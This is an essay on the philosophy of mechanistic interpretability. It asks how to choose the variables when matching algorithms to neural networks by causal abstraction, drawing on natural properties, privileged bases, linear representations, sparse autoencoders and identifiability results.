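The criterion of separate control does not help to choose between alignment maps. If a map is one-to-one and covers all possible activations of a layer and all combinations of values of the new coordinates, an experimenter can always set one coordinate and hold the others fixed. Such a map also meets McDonald's requirements, because each activation pattern gives every coordinate exactly one value. Practical manipulability does not narrow the choice either, because an experimenter can write any pattern into the layer. Danks's noise test usually does not apply, since a layer ordinarily computes its activations without randomness.

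Sparseness is more useful. In the toy network that copies its first bit, H1 depends only on the first input, H2 only on the second, and the output only on H1, so there are three arrows. The contrived coordinates Y1 and Y2 each depend on both inputs, and the output depends on both coordinates, so there are six. The maps in the general proof have the same defect, because each new coordinate identifies the complete pattern of activations in its layer.

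Sparseness can also count against neurons. In the small network that answers "true" if both inputs are 1, each neuron depends on both inputs and the output depends on both neurons, again giving six arrows. After the rotation by −20°, each coordinate depends on only one input, so there are four arrows. Choosing the sparser description therefore selects the rotated variables over the neurons here, and the neurons over the contrived variables in the other network, without ranking properties by how natural they are. Sparseness would be harder to judge in large networks, because almost every neuron depends at least slightly on every neuron in the layer before. Researchers would have to decide how weak a dependence must be for them to ignore it.

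Stability also counts against contrived maps. The construction in the toy network determines Y1 for only sixteen activation patterns, so a small disturbance to the activations could change Y1 completely without changing the output. A smooth version of the map would survive small disturbances, but nothing in its construction would make it work on new kinds of input.

Proportionality, at least in its original form, gives a reason to describe networks with algorithms at all. In the hand-built equality network, two neurons hold 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, when the first two inputs differ. The rest of the network treats these patterns the same way, so B1 leaves out a distinction that doesn't affect the output. This makes B1 a better variable than the pair of activations, for the same reason that "red" is better than a list of shades.

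However, the criteria do not clearly favour M over M*. M has six arrows and M* has seven, but M* has only five without the idle D1. Stability favours M*, because D2 always has the same effect on the answer. In M, changing B1 from 0 to 1 changes the answer from no to yes if B2 is 1, but from yes to no if B2 is 0. Proportionality also favours M*, because the answer changes exactly when D2 does. These comparisons hold even if the device is wired like M, provided that we count the compound operation on B1 and B2 as an intervention on D2.

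Restricting researchers to rotations would not solve this problem. In the small network that answers "true" if both inputs are 1, a different rotation gives one coordinate proportional to H1 + H2 and another proportional to H1 − H2. The output depends only on the first. If we drop the second, three arrows remain, one fewer than before. The explanation is now that the network answered "true" because the sum it compares with a threshold was high enough. This is accurate, stable and proportional, but it leaves out almost everything a researcher would want to know. We could give the same kind of explanation for any network that chooses between two answers by comparing a score with a threshold, much as we could say "something happened that makes pigeons peck" in the pigeon example.

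Woodward could respond that such a description omits real dependences, which he counts as a defect. We could answer more what-if questions with separate variables for the two inputs than with their combined score. But we could answer still more with a description of every neuron, so this criterion favours adding detail, which conflicts with sparseness. The choice between M and M* then depends on how much weight we give each criterion, and the aim of predicting the effects of interventions does not determine those weights.

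### Naturalness as the absence of fine-tuning

*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) uses "naturalness" for something quite different from Lewis's distinction. Its aim is to infer causal effects from data collected without interventions. Many methods for this assume that if two variables are independent in such data, neither affects the other. The assumption fails when two influences cancel out.

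For example, suppose each unit of a hidden variable U raises V1 by 0.8 and directly raises V2 by 1, while each unit of V1 lowers V2 by 0.8. If U and V1 both have a variance of 1, the association due to U exactly cancels the effect of V1 on V2, so V1 and V2 are uncorrelated even though setting V1 would change V2. An exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but finite data can't distinguish it from a close one.

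Soares and colleagues therefore assume that a weak association is not the result of strong influences that nearly cancel. They treat the strength of the association as a limit on the strength of the causal effect, and use randomised trials on similar problems to learn how tight that limit should be. This avoids the need to decide whether two variables are exactly independent, but it requires trials on problems that really are similar.

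Their assumption concerns the strengths of causal relations between variables that researchers have already chosen. Using it to choose the variables would be risky, because a translation can remove a cancellation. In the example, let N be U − 0.8 × V1. N and V1 are uncorrelated, and V2 is N plus noise, so the new description contains no finely balanced influences and no effect of V1 on V2. If we preferred N to U for that reason, we would conclude that V1 is not a cause of V2, even though an experiment that changed V1 and left U alone would still change V2.

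## The view that control is enough for implementation and prediction decides what explains

Neither the theory of natural properties nor Woodward's criteria give a clear reason to prefer M to M*. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard place no limit on the translations that can show what a network implements. They accept that a network then implements every algorithm that Theorem 1 covers. They think this does little harm, because anyone who has the translation can control the network in the algorithm's terms. They treat whether the algorithm explains what the network does as a separate question, which depends on whether the algorithm helps us predict new behaviour.

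### Control in the algorithm's terms

They start from the principle that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system. They call this "no computation without abstraction". At first they leave open whether implementation requires anything more, but after considering the triviality argument, they say they are inclined to think it does not.

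Their reason comes from Woodward's interventionist account, on which a good explanation provides information about what would happen under interventions. Any translation that fits the definition provides this information. In the toy network that copies its first bit, an experimenter can use the contrived map to work out which activations to set to change V, the variable for whether the two bits are equal. This operation and its effect are real even though the network never compares its bits.

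Geiger, Harding and Icard liken Theorem 1 to results that people usually welcome. In 1970, Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In 2024, Richens and Everitt argued that robust agents learn causal models of the world. These results let us infer something about a system's internal structure from its successful behaviour. Theorem 1 could be welcome in the same way, since its proof shows how to control a network through familiar concepts such as "same shape".

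The comparison is only partly convincing. The earlier results imply that a successful agent has one kind of structure, which rules out successful agents that lack it. Theorem 1 implies that the network implements every algorithm for the task at once, which doesn't tell us what makes the network succeed. An experimenter who knows enough to follow the recipe could also produce the same outputs by overwriting activations directly, without mentioning V.

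Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that the operations may be too complex for anyone to perform or even work out. This might make us reluctant to say that the proof provides good causal explanations. How much it matters depends on whether people must be able to perform the manipulations in practice, as Holland wanted, or whether the manipulations need only be possible in principle, as Woodward holds.

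### Intervention algebras

Control would be less useful if changing one variable disturbed the others, or if the result depended on the order in which we changed them. Setting ordinary variables avoids both problems. Setting X and then Y has the same result as setting Y and then X, and if we set X twice, only the second value counts. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define an intervention algebra as a set of operations that combine in the same way as settings of variables, and they prove that these two rules are enough to capture that structure. To find the result of a long series of settings, we can delete each one that a later setting overrides and perform the rest in any order.

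Some operations break the rules that hold for setting a variable to a value. For example, setting a variable to the same value twice has the same effect as setting it once, but flipping a variable between 0 and 1 twice restores its original value.

Other operations follow the rules even though they don't set any whole variable in the original model. Suppose a variable holds the number 4,827. Changing the tens digit to 3 and the units digit to 0 gives 4,830 in either order. Changing the tens digit to 9 after that replaces the 3. We can therefore treat each digit as a separate variable. Setting one digit doesn't replace the number's function with a constant, because the other digits still depend on their usual causes.

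We can construct such operations for any translation. To set one of the new variables, we work out what the system would ordinarily do next and translate the result into the new variables. We then overwrite the variable we want to change, leave the others alone and translate back. If F(v) is the system's ordinary next state and τ is the translation, the operation replaces F(v) with

τ⁻¹(τ(F(v)) with the chosen entry overwritten).

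If we perform two such operations in a row, translating back at the end of the first cancels translating forward at the start of the second. Together they overwrite two entries in a list, so their order doesn't matter unless both overwrite the same entry, in which case the later value replaces the earlier one.

Geiger, Harding and Icard can therefore call the control modular. In M*, an experimenter can change B1 without changing B2, even though this requires giving D2 a new function. The toy network allows the same kind of control. If we start from input 01 and set Y1 to 1 and Y2 to 3, in either order, the activations are the same and the network outputs 0.

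However, the argument relies only on the translation being one-to-one. The map in the proof of Theorem 1 provides an intervention algebra just as a rotation does, so we cannot use this requirement to choose between them. The operations fit together even if nothing in the network's wiring corresponds to them.

Abstraction itself doesn't depend on these rules. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) stays closer to older definitions, which require only that the matching preserve a partial order on interventions. For example, setting both B1 and B2 to 1 ranks above setting only B1 to 1, so the matched interventions have to rank the same way.

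### What implementation leaves out

Many people will still deny that M* implements M. If a child solved the hierarchical equality task by working like M*, we might not want to explain her success by saying that she represents whether two faces match. Geiger, Harding and Icard take this intuition seriously, but say that interventionism alone cannot justify it, since the translation already lets us answer the relevant what-if questions. They find it hard to imagine what more we could demand if we wanted to explain only one precisely defined relation between inputs and outputs.

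Usually, though, we see only a small sample of what a system does, and we want a short description that also covers the rest. Tasks are often loosely defined too. A benchmark for summarising text contains a limited set of examples, and nobody believes that they cover everything the task involves. We may also want to know how a system will behave after further training. A map that fits a fixed list of inputs may not help with any of this.

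In their example, a child sees two shapes and two faces and correctly judges whether both pairs show the same relation. We might suppose that she uses M, with A1 and A2 standing for the shapes and A3 and A4 for the faces. If she can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, we would expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces. The arrows provide the values of A3 and A4, B2 records whether they match, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. If she failed, we would conclude that the original test had not measured the general ability and that B2 represents, at best, sameness within a limited range of things.

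This example does not by itself favour M over M*. Once the child has turned the arrows into values of A3 and A4, M* also gives the right answers, because the two circuits agree on every input. Even if both fit everything she can already do, they suggest different predictions about how she would learn to compare arrows. A child who works like M has to learn which of four ordered pairs of arrows match, and can then combine this with what she knows about shapes. A child who works like M* has no separate comparison of the second pair, so she may have to learn the answers to sixteen combinations of shapes and arrows.

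An algorithm can guide predictions about new inputs only if the system itself connects those inputs to the right variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard see little hope of this if the variables are "sufficiently foreign to the way the system itself works". Variables native to the system are more likely to be a good guide to what it will do. They suggest this may be a reason to concentrate on linear maps, and they cite experiments in which variables found with such maps helped predict how language models handled new versions of a task. But they expect the appropriate restrictions on maps to differ between kinds of system, such as brains and artificial networks.

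They also give a reason to expect simple algorithms to predict well. We look for compact, general and efficient algorithms when explaining a system, and a system that learns from limited examples may end up with a similar solution. They cite evidence that humans and neural networks favour compact rules, and that networks sometimes replace memorised answers with general methods. This makes a simple algorithm a sensible first hypothesis, but it doesn't show that any particular network uses it.

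### Information, use and misrepresentation

If we explain the child's success by saying that she noticed two matching faces, we also attribute a representation to her. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for representation that Harding summarised in 2023. R represents a property P in a task only if R carries information about P, the system uses this information to perform the task, and R can misrepresent P.

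B2 in circuit M meets all three. It is 1 exactly when the two faces match, and the circuit needs its value to give the right answer. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets B2 to 0, the circuit treats them as different and answers wrongly.

The conditions are also easy to meet under an unusual translation. To decide what value B1 has in M*, Geiger, Harding and Icard ask which operation would leave the circuit's behaviour unchanged. If the first two objects match, setting B1 to 1 changes nothing, while setting it to 0 reverses the answer. In this sense M* represents the match, and they conclude that it meets all three conditions. By the same reasoning, the network that copies its first bit represents whether its two bits are equal. V carries this information on every ordinary run, changing V changes the output, and an experimenter can give V the wrong value.

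A critic could object that only the experimenter uses V, not the network. A result in *Parasite Features* raises the same worry about a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Sutter and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a 1 when adding two-digit numbers. They found a two-dimensional subspace through which they could change the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. But removing this subspace from the activations lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1 per cent. The small drop suggests that the model doesn't need this variable to add, though it is not conclusive because models sometimes compensate for missing parts.

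The carry variable meets the second condition if "use" means only that changing a variable changes the output. It probably fails if "use" means that the model's ordinary calculation relies on the variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard's remarks about M* suggest the weaker reading. But they consider it sensible to apply a stricter standard when we want to predict new cases, and attribute a representation to a system only if it plays a pivotal role in how the system generalises.

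The condition about misrepresentation raises a different problem, because a variable in an exact abstraction can be wrong only when an experimenter interferes. On every ordinary run, it has the value that the algorithm gives it. Real children and networks make mistakes without interference. Suppose the child says that two faces differ whenever one of them is upside down. We could describe her judgements exactly with a variable that is 1 if the faces match and both are upright. This variable never misrepresents anything, because it is always right about whether both conditions hold. If we use B2 instead, we wrongly predict some of her answers, but we can say that she failed to recognise a match. Treating her answer as a mistake therefore means preferring the simpler, less accurate description.

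Prediction can sometimes justify this preference. If the child soon gets used to upside-down faces, or has no such trouble with arrows, the simpler description will better predict what she does next. If the trouble persists with every new kind of object, we should include it in the description. Researchers face the same choice when interchange intervention accuracy, which Geiger and colleagues treat as a measure of approximate abstraction, is below 1. They can count the exceptions as errors or write them into the algorithm, but an algorithm with enough exceptions would fit almost any behaviour.

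### Whether "implementation" still means anything

If a network implements every algorithm that solves its task, we seem to learn little more from "the network implements M" than from "the network solves the task". Geiger, Harding and Icard can reply that we also learn that there is a set of operations through which someone could control the network in terms of M. This is true as a claim about one network, but it doesn't distinguish M from the other algorithms that Theorem 1 covers.

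Their better reply is that implementation and explanation are separate subjects. They want a notion of implementation that does not depend on how a system learned, so that a hand-built network and a trained one can implement the same algorithm. They also allow for a richer notion that requires the system to represent the same things as the algorithm. Separating implementation from explanation has another advantage that they don't mention. If successful prediction were part of the definition of implementation, whether a network implements M could depend on which predictions interest us.

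One could also avoid much of the problem by always saying which translations are allowed. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues define abstraction relative to a stated class of maps, whereas the definition used by Geiger, Harding and Icard requires only that some translation exist. Saying that a rotation matches M to a network is much more informative than saying that some translation does. But this again raises the question of which class to choose.

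Geiger, Harding and Icard could borrow a defence from Richmond's *How Computation Explains* (2022). Richmond argues that computational explanations help cognitive scientists build clear models of the causal structures they are looking for, and that we can understand how they do so without a metaphysics of computation. If Richmond is right, it matters less that the definition of implementation is permissive, because the explanation comes from the model and the causal structure it describes.

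The remaining disagreement with critics is partly about words. Sutter and colleagues argue that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful feature, one that accurately reflects the reasoning behind a model's output. Geiger, Harding and Icard could agree, and say that the model implements the algorithm containing the carry variable but that this algorithm does not explain the model's answers. Both sides could also agree that such a match does no harm until someone mistakes it for an account of how the model works. People can easily make that mistake, since most who hear that a network implements an algorithm will take this as an explanation. Under the permissive definition, a researcher who reports a successful match must still provide separate evidence that it explains anything.

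### Whether "native" means "natural"

That evidence is supposed to come from variables native to the system, but Geiger, Harding and Icard do not define "native". They also call the maps behind Theorem 1 "gerrymandered", Lewis's word for unnatural properties. A defender of natural properties might suspect that they have reintroduced naturalness under another name.

They could reply that a variable is native only relative to a particular system. This fits their expectation that the right restrictions will differ between brains and artificial networks, though they do not use that expectation to answer this objection. B1 is native to a device wired like M, where a single gate computes it, but not to one wired like M*, even though the equality it stands for is just as natural in both cases. A follower of Lewis could answer that the physical basis of B1 is less natural in the second device. That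 may be true, but the wiring alone lets us distinguish the two cases.

The appeal to prediction makes it harder to avoid natural properties, because Goodman's puzzle about grue was about predicting unobserved cases. We could define a variable that is 1 if two faces match or two arrows differ. Like B2, it fits everything the child has done with faces, but it implies that she will get the task wrong with arrows. Before testing her with arrows, most of us would expect B2 to predict better. If only natural properties can justify this expectation, the appeal to prediction depends on them.

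Geiger, Harding and Icard don't address this, but they could reply that the puzzle arises for every science, so it gives causal abstraction no special need for natural properties. They could also reply that we can test the child with arrows and reject whichever variable leads to the wrong prediction, without first ranking the two by naturalness. Such tests don't solve Goodman's puzzle, because some objects will always remain untested. But researchers can use them to rule out particular rivals, which may be enough to choose between the algorithms they actually propose.

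Appealing to native variables also risks circularity. If "native" means "useful for predicting new behaviour", it is trivial that native variables predict well. To explain why they do, we need a way to identify them before we see how well they predict. Geiger, Harding and Icard tentatively suggest linear maps for this purpose, and say that we need to understand how a system works and how it learns. They do not turn this into a test that a researcher could apply to a particular network.

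## The view that the trained network fixes its own variables

We might be able to identify a network's native variables in advance by examining how it works. Its architecture treats some quantities differently from others, and training determines which quantities it relies on. If these facts single out a set of variables, causal abstraction does not need a theory of natural properties.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a general version of this view. They argue that a network that succeeds on new inputs must have learned some structure, and that its internal computations are an implicit explanation of its outputs. On their view, researchers extract this explanation rather than impose their own. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it gives for each layer match the network's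 activations.

This aim seems reasonable, but it doesn't tell us which variables to use. An algorithm's intermediate state might be "the first pair matches", while an activation pattern is a list of numbers, so we need an alignment map to compare them. By Theorem 1, almost any algorithm will match the network if we can choose the map freely. A defender of this view therefore has to say which quantities in the network count as its variables. The main candidates are neurons, directions in activation space, and sparse features that a second network learns from the activations.

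### Neurons and privileged bases

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons different from other coordinates we could use for the same layer. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, −1) before ReLU and (1, 0) after it. If we first rotate the plane by 45 degrees, (1, −1) becomes (√2, 0). ReLU leaves this point unchanged because neither coordinate is negative, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

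In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes a privileged basis if something about the architecture makes those axes special. They expect a privileged basis to encourage networks to store features along its axes, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out how special the neurons are. They asked which invertible matrices A have a partner B such that

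ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x), for every x.

For ReLU, these are exactly the matrices that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. This set of matrices also determines the neuron axes, since any finite set of directions that every one of these matrices maps onto itself must lie along those axes. Without an activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies and no axes are special. For example, the hidden neurons in the earlier two-neuron network that answers "true" if both inputs are 1 have no activation function. They therefore give no reason to prefer H1 and H2 to the two inputs, or the two inputs to their sum and difference.

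Experiments suggest that this symmetry affects what networks learn. Godfrey and colleagues transformed one layer of a trained image classifier, froze the network up to that layer, and retrained the rest. A random rotation reduced accuracy much more than reordering and rescaling the neurons did. In another test, rotating the axes of an image network reduced the share of units that matched a human concept, except in networks with no activation function at that point. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that the choice of activation function influences which axes activations cluster around after training.

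Networks trained from different random starts have partly similar neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image networks of the same design and found that the networks matched better along their neuron axes than along rotated ones. But one network's neurons aren't just a reordering of another's. When Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, reordering and rescaling the neurons in between worked fairly well, but a general linear map worked better. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that the basis matters but that no unique basis is needed for the same accuracy.

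In a transformer, the argument from activation functions applies to the neurons inside each layer but not to the residual stream, where researchers often look for variables. The residual stream is a list of numbers at each position in the text. Each layer reads from it and adds output to it through weight matrices. If we rotate the stream by R and replace each reading matrix W with WR⁻¹, the layer receives the same input, since (WR⁻¹)(Rx) = Wx. If we also rotate what each layer writes by R, the network computes the same function, but the stream has different coordinates.

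Even so, training can favour some coordinates of the residual stream. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, their values would be spread across many coordinates and such outliers would be rare.

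They showed that rounding errors and the way the model normalises its activations were unlikely to be the cause. They then trained models with random rotations wherever a layer read from the residual stream or wrote to it. These models performed as well as the original, but their residual streams had no privileged basis. The remaining candidate was Adam, a training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports this explanation, reporting that a small language model trained with a simpler algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, had no privileged basis in its residual stream.

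The outlier coordinates are a repeatable effect of training, but the model can perform its task without them. A defender of this view therefore can't treat everything that training singles out as a variable suitable for explanation.

Neurons also make poor variables when a network represents more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

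Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. When a network arranges five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a strength of 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour. ReLU can remove these false signals if few features are active at once. The network can then represent three more features than if each had its own axis. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, which seems to be common in language models.

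### The linear representation hypothesis

Someone who no longer treats individual neurons as the natural variables can still appeal to how neurons use the previous layer's activations. Each neuron first computes a weighted sum of those activations, so it can extract a variable in one step if the variable is stored along a direction. A variable stored in another way may take several layers to decode. Elhage, Hume and colleagues add that storing features along directions helps a network apply what it has learned about one feature to new combinations of features. They conclude that non-linear storage is possible but generally inefficient.

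This argument gives a reason, based on how the network works, to distrust the maps behind Theorem 1. In the toy network that copies its first bit, V is the variable for whether the bits are equal. No weighted sum of a and b separates the inputs where the bits are equal from those where they differ, so a neuron in the next layer couldn't read V in one step.

The argument can even favour M over M*. B1 and B2 are directly readable in the first hidden layer of the hand-built equality network, because weighted sums of the activations show whether each pair matches. D2 isn't directly readable there, because the two pairs have the same relation when both match or neither does, and no weighted sum with a threshold separates those two cases from the others.

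However, linearity usually allows more than one set of variables. If two variables have their own directions, so do their sum and difference, and a later neuron can read all four equally easily. Elhage, Hume and colleagues say that features such as "cat" and "car" seem more fundamental than "cat plus car", but a neuron's ability to read their directions doesn't explain why.

*How are linear representations learned?* by Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) examines how training produces linear structure. The paper considers objects that are square or round and red or blue. For each colour, the difference between the average activations for square and round objects gives a direction for shape. The two directions are parallel if the network represents shape the same way for red and blue objects. Yang and colleagues measure how closely the directions align using the cosine of the angle between them,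 which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if at right angles.

For a simple two-layer linear network, they derived how this cosine changes during training. Its final value is

α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ)).

Here νₓ describes the inputs and νᵧ the target outputs. Each measures how strong an interaction between shape and colour is relative to shape itself. The interaction separates red squares and blue circles from the other two combinations. If νₓ is 0.5 and νᵧ is 0.02, α is about 0.82. If the training labels record shape and colour separately, νᵧ is 0 and the directions end up exactly parallel.

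Real networks often fall short of this. The score of an image network that Yang and colleagues trained stayed well below 1 and did not rise steadily. They also showed that activation functions weaken the alignment, which depends more on the inputs and less on the targets in ReLU networks than in linear ones. Linear structure is therefore a matter of degree and depends partly on the data.

The formula also has an awkward implication for the equality task, which they don't discuss. If we replace shape and colour with B1 and B2, their interaction is D2, the correct answer. Training on labels that contain only this answer doesn't directly encourage the network to represent B1 in the same direction whatever the value of B2. In the linear model, training would make B1's directions for the two values of B2 less parallel if the layer's inputs already contained some of the interaction. This may partly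 explain why rotations found the separate equalities in early layers but not in late ones. It also means that the best variables may differ from layer to layer, so we can't expect training to favour M throughout a network.

### Circles, onions and Othello

The simplest version of the hypothesis gives each concept a single direction, but some concepts don't fit in one direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. A point on a circle in a plane has two coordinates, and neither alone stands for a particular day. The version that allows linear subspaces can accommodate these circles by treating the whole plane containing each one as a variable.

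Small recurrent networks provide a stronger counterexample. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and update a single list of activations. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás and colleagues trained them to repeat a sequence of symbols. The larger networks learned linear representations. The smallest stored symbols from different positions in the sequence in the same directions, but at different orders of magnitude.

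The digits of 4,827 work in a similar way. Each digit has its own scale, but no linear function of the number gives the tens digit, because we have to remove the larger digits first. Csordás and colleagues could predict and change the stored symbols only with interventions that took these scales into account, so a researcher who allowed only linear maps would have missed the variables these networks used. The networks were very small and had to store a lot, so the result refutes the claim that all networks use linear representations but is weaker evidence about large language models.

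Another apparent counterexample came from the board game Othello. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from earlier moves, without showing it a board. Non-linear probes accurately recovered the colour of the disc on each square, but linear probes did much worse. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues relabelled each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move. Linear probes then worked well, and they could change the model's predicted moves by adding vectors along the probes' directions.

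Colour and ownership are related in the same way as the variables of M and M*. Working out a disc's colour requires knowing both whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is. The network's task did not require colour, because the rules depend on which discs belong to the current player. This is good evidence that a network can have its own variables, different from the ones a researcher first thinks of. But if researchers could redefine the features whenever a linear probe failed, no one could refute the hypothesis. The interventions matter here because they provide evidence for the new variables that does not depend on the probes' success.

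### How Llama adds months

Even if activations contain a clear geometric structure, the network may not use it for the calculation we have in mind. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this on the language model Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months in a circle, so it could find the answer by moving halfway round, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

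The researchers used distributed alignment search at the last position of the question, training it separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. Before the block of neurons in layer 18, they could replace the starting month, day or hour and the number added to it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. After that block, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while accuracy for the answer rose to 100 per cent. The model seemed to combine the two numbers in that block, but the circle of answers didn't reliably appear at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

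The team then copied the activations representing the sum in "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February", about as often as it answered comparable questions correctly without intervention. Copying activations in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60 per cent of cases. The model also distinguished sums of 9 from sums of 21, although both correspond to September. These results would be hard to explain if the model were moving round a circle of twelve months.

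Llama did this addition using several other circles, with periods suited to ordinary decimal numbers. On a circle with a period of 10, for example, 4 and 14 occupy the same point, so the position records the last digit. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of those in the block, that carried out the addition in all four tasks. The neurons fell into groups, each with its own period.

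The results support the view that training gives a network its own variables, since the same neurons and circles played a part in tasks with different answers. They also show why we can't identify those variables from geometry alone. The circle of months is easy to find and fits the task well, but the model didn't use it to combine the numbers. Some uncertainty remains about the decimal circles, because the team had to increase the features to ten times their normal size to change the model's answer through them. Later layers may therefore also rely on something else. The search for the inputs and answers was also limited to linear subspaces, so it couldn't have found variables stored nonlinearly, like the layers of an onion. Linear searches can also find features that the network doesn't ordinarily use.

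### Sparse features

Distributed alignment search needs a hypothesis about the algorithm before it can look for variables. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for features in the activations without one. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which tries to reconstruct x from f. Each feature has its own direction, and the decoder adds these directions together in proportion to the feature strengths. Training typically minimises

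‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where x̂ is the reconstruction, S(f) is a penalty for using too many features at once, and λ is the weight of that penalty. Some versions simply keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

Unlike linearity, sparsity gives a reason to prefer some directions to others. If a network stores five rarely active features in a pentagon, an autoencoder that uses those five directions can often describe an activation with one of them. With other directions, it would usually need two or more.

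But sparsity can also favour the wrong units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, consider a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six features can give each colour and shape its own feature, so that describing a blue square takes two. With nine, it can give each combination its own feature, so that a blue square takes only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature description, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

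Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of units that can't be divided further. They tested whether autoencoders find such units in GPT-2 Small, using autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features. Some features from a larger autoencoder improved a smaller one's reconstructions when added to it, so the smaller one had missed information. They also trained autoencoders on the feature directions of other autoencoders, and found that the feature for "Einstein" could be broken down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

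The features a sparse autoencoder finds can change even when its size stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a single feature in the other autoencoder. Only 42 per cent of features were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent for the larger model Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each were missing from the other eight. Some of these had clear interpretations, so we can't dismiss them all as noise. Agreement was lower for larger autoencoders and higher with longer training or an older design.

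Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the two studies used different models and autoencoder sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

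Removing stable features also damaged both the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of the unstable features more often concerned spelling fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

The unstable features changed from run to run but occupied a similar subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders often found the same subspace but learned different axes within it. They reproduced this in artificial data with known features, where the autoencoders recovered the right subspace but not the individual features. In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace doesn't narrow the choice of variables much, because its effective number of dimensions was about 60 per cent of the layer's total.

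Someone looking for privileged variables could therefore use the stable features and treat the unstable ones only as a group. But stability shows only that the training method gives consistent results, and these might be consistently wrong. In the colour and shape example, every autoencoder with nine features might learn "blue square", even if the network never uses that combination as a unit. Experiments on the network would still have to show that it uses the stable features separately.

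### What identifiability theorems guarantee

Identifiability theorems offer an alternative to comparing training runs. They give assumptions under which any successful method would have to find the same variables. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a quantity is identifiable up to a class of alternatives if we can determine from the evidence which class is right, but not which member of it. For example, we might recover two variables but not know their order or their units.

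Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that we can't recover hidden variables from observations alone without assuming additional structure. For example, if two independent variables are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, their values fill a square evenly. We can twist the contents of a circle inside that square, turning the inner rings further than the outer ones, without changing any areas, so the points still fill the square evenly. The new coordinates are also independent and evenly spread, and we can't tell from the data which pair is the original. The non-Gaussian clues that help recover variables from linear mixtures don't help with a twist like this.

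Researchers in causal representation learning look for assumptions strong enough to rule out such alternatives. They usually assume that a set of true variables generated the observations through an unknown function, and that they have data from several interventions on those variables. Under suitable conditions, they can then recover the variables up to their order and scale. The remaining ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't mix variables together.

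Sparse shift autoencoders use pairs of examples that differ in an unknown set of concepts. According to Joshi and colleagues, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, if its assumptions hold. But the concepts it can recover depend on how the examples differ, so it can't separate sentiment from topic if the sentiment of a text changes whenever its topic does.

Often a concept occupies a block of several coordinates, and the evidence identifies only the block as a whole. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that we can then redescribe each block in any one-to-one way and move its coordinates to new positions without breaking any constructive abstraction built on the blocks, as long as we keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other one-to-one change of variables breaks at least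 one such abstraction, though it may preserve others. In a small experiment with artificial data, they also transferred interventions on blocks between separately trained models, with approximately the intended effects.

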